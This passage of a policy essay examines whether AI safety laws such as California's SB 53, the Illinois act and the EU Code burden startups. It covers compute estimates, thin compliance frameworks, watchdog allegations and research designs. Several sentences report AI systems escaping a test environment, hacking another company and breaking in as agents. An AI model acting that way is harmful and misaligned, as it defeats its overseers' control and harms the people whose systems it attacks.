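Reflection AI is a more useful case. Two former DeepMind researchers founded it in early 2024, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. It raised $2 billion in October 2025, just after Newsom signed SB 53, and roughly $2.5 billion more in March 2026, after the law took effect. It released the weights of its first open model, Beam, on October 16, 2026 (Marshall 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

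Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, and its initial training covered 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

Reflection then used reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks and learned from the results. If each attempt averaged 50,000 tokens, which is a guess, and each token took eight operations per parameter to generate and learn from, this stage added about 9 × 10^23 operations. The total would reach 10^25 only if attempts averaged around 350,000 tokens, so Beam is probably below both thresholds.

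No state law required Reflection to document Beam's tests, and the EU's duties for systemic-risk models probably didn't either. Yet the technical report has a safety chapter of about 40 pages. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and includes tests by two outside companies, Gray Swan and Irregular. Reflection AI's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* also mentions a published safety framework and a separate safety report.

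The motive is probably commercial. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) presents Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that won't or can't use Chinese models. These customers have good reason to ask how a supplier tested its product.

Reflection's example shows only that a rich newcomer can document its tests, and most startups can't spend as much as it does. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection spends roughly $150 million a month on rented computing. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, Beam's initial training cost about $13 million (6,144 chips for 21.9 days) and the reinforcement learning about $28 million (10,500 chips for four weeks). A $2 million documentation bill would be 5% of the cost of those two runs, but by FutureSearch's estimate Reflection spends that much on computing every ten hours.

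### Frameworks written for the law

Writing a frontier framework has become easier. In August 2025, METR updated an example framework with sample wording and blanks to fill in, based mainly on the EU Code (METR, 2025). It is in the public domain, so small developers can copy as much as they like.

Large developers have also found ways to save work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers both California's law and the EU Code in only about 20 pages. OpenAI describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

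Anthropic separated its documents in a similar way. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stricter oversight, and calls the framework significantly thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy because it defines levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards.

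This is a predictable response to a law that penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, since companies can reduce their risk of penalties by promising less. It also weakens the indirect pressure to keep records, because Illinois's auditors may never ask about tests that appear only in a voluntary policy. However, entrants can keep their costs down by imitating a thin framework.

### Allegations, but no known fine

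The Midas Project, a watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times. The first case, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project argued that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which the company believed it couldn't (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous.

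The next allegation concerned documentation more directly. In its May framework, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. It then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did publish evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law.

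The dispute is only about publication if OpenAI assigned the tiers internally. If it never assigned them, it skipped an assessment it had promised. A dated internal record would show which happened, but SB 53 imposes no general duty to keep one.

One dispute concerned which version of a model Google had tested. In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher recounts that Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said it had run additional ones. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, which made the Midas Project suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.

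California doesn't appear to have fined anyone over these or other allegations. The largest possible fine for three violations would be $3 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI.

The law also did not cover the year's most serious known incident, in which OpenAI's AI escaped from a test environment in July. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers this gap a mistake.

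In Europe, the Commission has had its powers for only four months, and it sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents, so record-keeping wouldn't be the main issue in these cases, although the companies' test transcripts would be obvious evidence.

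Delays have had causes other than record-keeping duties. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company decided that GPT-6 Astra needed stronger safeguards before release because tests showed it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Writing down the test results was a small part of the work. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, but that was a year before the AI Act's duties for such models began.

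### The argument over who benefits

Some investors, startup groups and parts of the Trump administration say these laws protect large companies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said state rules were damaging startups. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged some consideration for startups in SB 53, but warned that regulating how companies develop AI could squeeze out startups and entrench the largest companies.

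In Illinois, critics said the new law was what the leading AI companies wanted and would create barriers for startups (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*). But Jeremy Kudon, who directs the American Innovators Network, a group that opposed the law, objected specifically to the annual audits and called everything else in it "defensible". A representative of TechNet, a technology trade group, also focused on the audits, telling legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

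Supporters reply that the laws cover only the largest companies. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes SB 53 this way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks by citing the law's revenue exemption. A California Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch", and AEI, usually sceptical of regulation, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point.

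The supporters have a stronger case than the critics on test records in the United States, where the revenue threshold exempts startups from nearly every requirement, including the audits Kudon objects to. The critics would have a stronger case in Europe, which has no such threshold. They could also argue that a legislature may lower a threshold later, or that investors care about the rules a company will face once it succeeds.

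### Do large developers want these laws?

The table shows the positions of five large developers. Most of the entries on the American laws come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), which covers events up to November 2025. The Illinois entries for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Dougherty.

| Developer | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
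|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerns, then cautious support | Endorsed | Welcomed at signing | Supported | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | Welcomed at signing | Supported | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade group objected to audits | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Opposed through trade groups | None known | Declined |
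| xAI | Elon Musk supported | No public stance | No public stance | None known | Signed |

OpenAI's position on SB 53 is unclear. Shen and Lim, in their explainer for the United States Studies Centre, describe OpenAI and Meta as giving the law soft support, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says OpenAI once opposed it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to align its rules with federal and global ones and avoid adding its own, a request closer to reluctance than to support or opposition.

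Large developers have mostly opposed the most expensive record-keeping rules and supported exemptions for small firms, the reverse of what we would expect if they wanted paperwork to keep rivals out. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which had the strictest record-keeping clause and no revenue exemption. Anthropic defended the exemption in SB 53. OpenAI, Google and Meta also called for federal rules to replace state ones, which would be odd if they expected the state laws to shield them from competition.

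This evidence covers only what companies said in public. A company can stay silent while its trade group lobbies, and it can endorse a mild law to prevent a harsher one. It may sincerely think a law is good while knowing that it will hurt competitors. The pattern makes a plan to exclude startups look unlikely, but it can't show how the laws will affect competition.

There is better evidence that the industry weakened the laws. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators cut back SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them, and New York dropped its replication clause after similar pressure. CSIS describes the resulting consensus as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". People who work on AI policy also move into companies and government. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, one of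 its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' risk summaries, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, and they don't prove that anyone's advice was biased.

Kudon and the Midas Project both complain that the large companies are regulating themselves. This kind of regulatory capture would harm the public by letting companies keep minimal test records, but it would do little to keep startups out, because minimal records are cheap to keep.

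In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. The request came a month after OpenAI's models hacked another company, which suggests that it was trying to repair its reputation. Continuous monitoring would produce far more logs than a pre-release test does, and someone would have to review them. If the amendment covered all frontier developers, regardless of revenue, it would be California's first substantial record-keeping burden on small ones.

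### Why the record can't isolate documentation

Too many other things changed at once to isolate the effect of the laws. Training costs kept rising, which alone would reduce the number of companies able to compete. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A researcher who saw only the dates might blame these delays on California's new law. In November a US rule restricted the use of advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies, which could slow some of the most likely new competitors.

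The number of developers is also far too small. Suppose two new developers would normally cross the threshold each year, arriving independently and at random, and the duty reduces this to 1.8. For an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard 5% significance test, the number of years of data needed on each side of the law's starting date is about

7.84 × (2 + 1.8) ÷ (2 − 1.8)² ≈ 745.

Even if the duty cut entry in half, a researcher would need about 24 years of data on each side of the comparison to detect the effect, so counting entrants won't settle the question soon enough to be useful.

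### A comparison that could

A researcher could learn more from release dates, by comparing when the same model becomes available in the United States and in the EU. Training costs and chip shortages delay a model everywhere, so they mostly cancel out. Other European rules, such as the GDPR, also apply to models below 10^25 operations, so the researcher can use those models to subtract the effect of these rules. Here is an example with invented numbers:

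| Models | Average EU delay before August 2025 | Average EU delay afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | 3 weeks | 7 weeks | +4 weeks |
| Below 10^25 operations | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | +2 weeks |

The extra two weeks would be the estimated effect of the systemic-risk duties. The comparison should become easier, because Epoch AI expects many models to cross such thresholds if the thresholds stay fixed. The comparison would not measure any delay that developers apply worldwide, such as by holding back the American release until the European paperwork is ready.

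A two-week estimate would still include time spent on testing and security as well as documentation. The AI Office could run a small experiment to separate them. If 40 developers were near or above the threshold, the office could give 20 of them, chosen at random, ready-made logging software and a sample Model Report that it would accept. The other 20 would get the same package a year later. All 40 would have to run the same tests, so any difference in staff time would come from documentation.

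If the first group averages 20 person-months per model and the second averages 26, the package saves six. With a standard deviation of six person-months in each group, the standard error of the difference is 6 × √(2/20), or about 1.9, so 40 developers would be enough to detect that saving. The office should report the results separately for first-time developers, who would probably benefit most from a template.

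The experiment would leave out organisations that gave up before training a model. The office could reach them by surveying groups that had raised money or won computing time for a large model and then abandoned it. The survey could mention regulation only after asking what stopped them.
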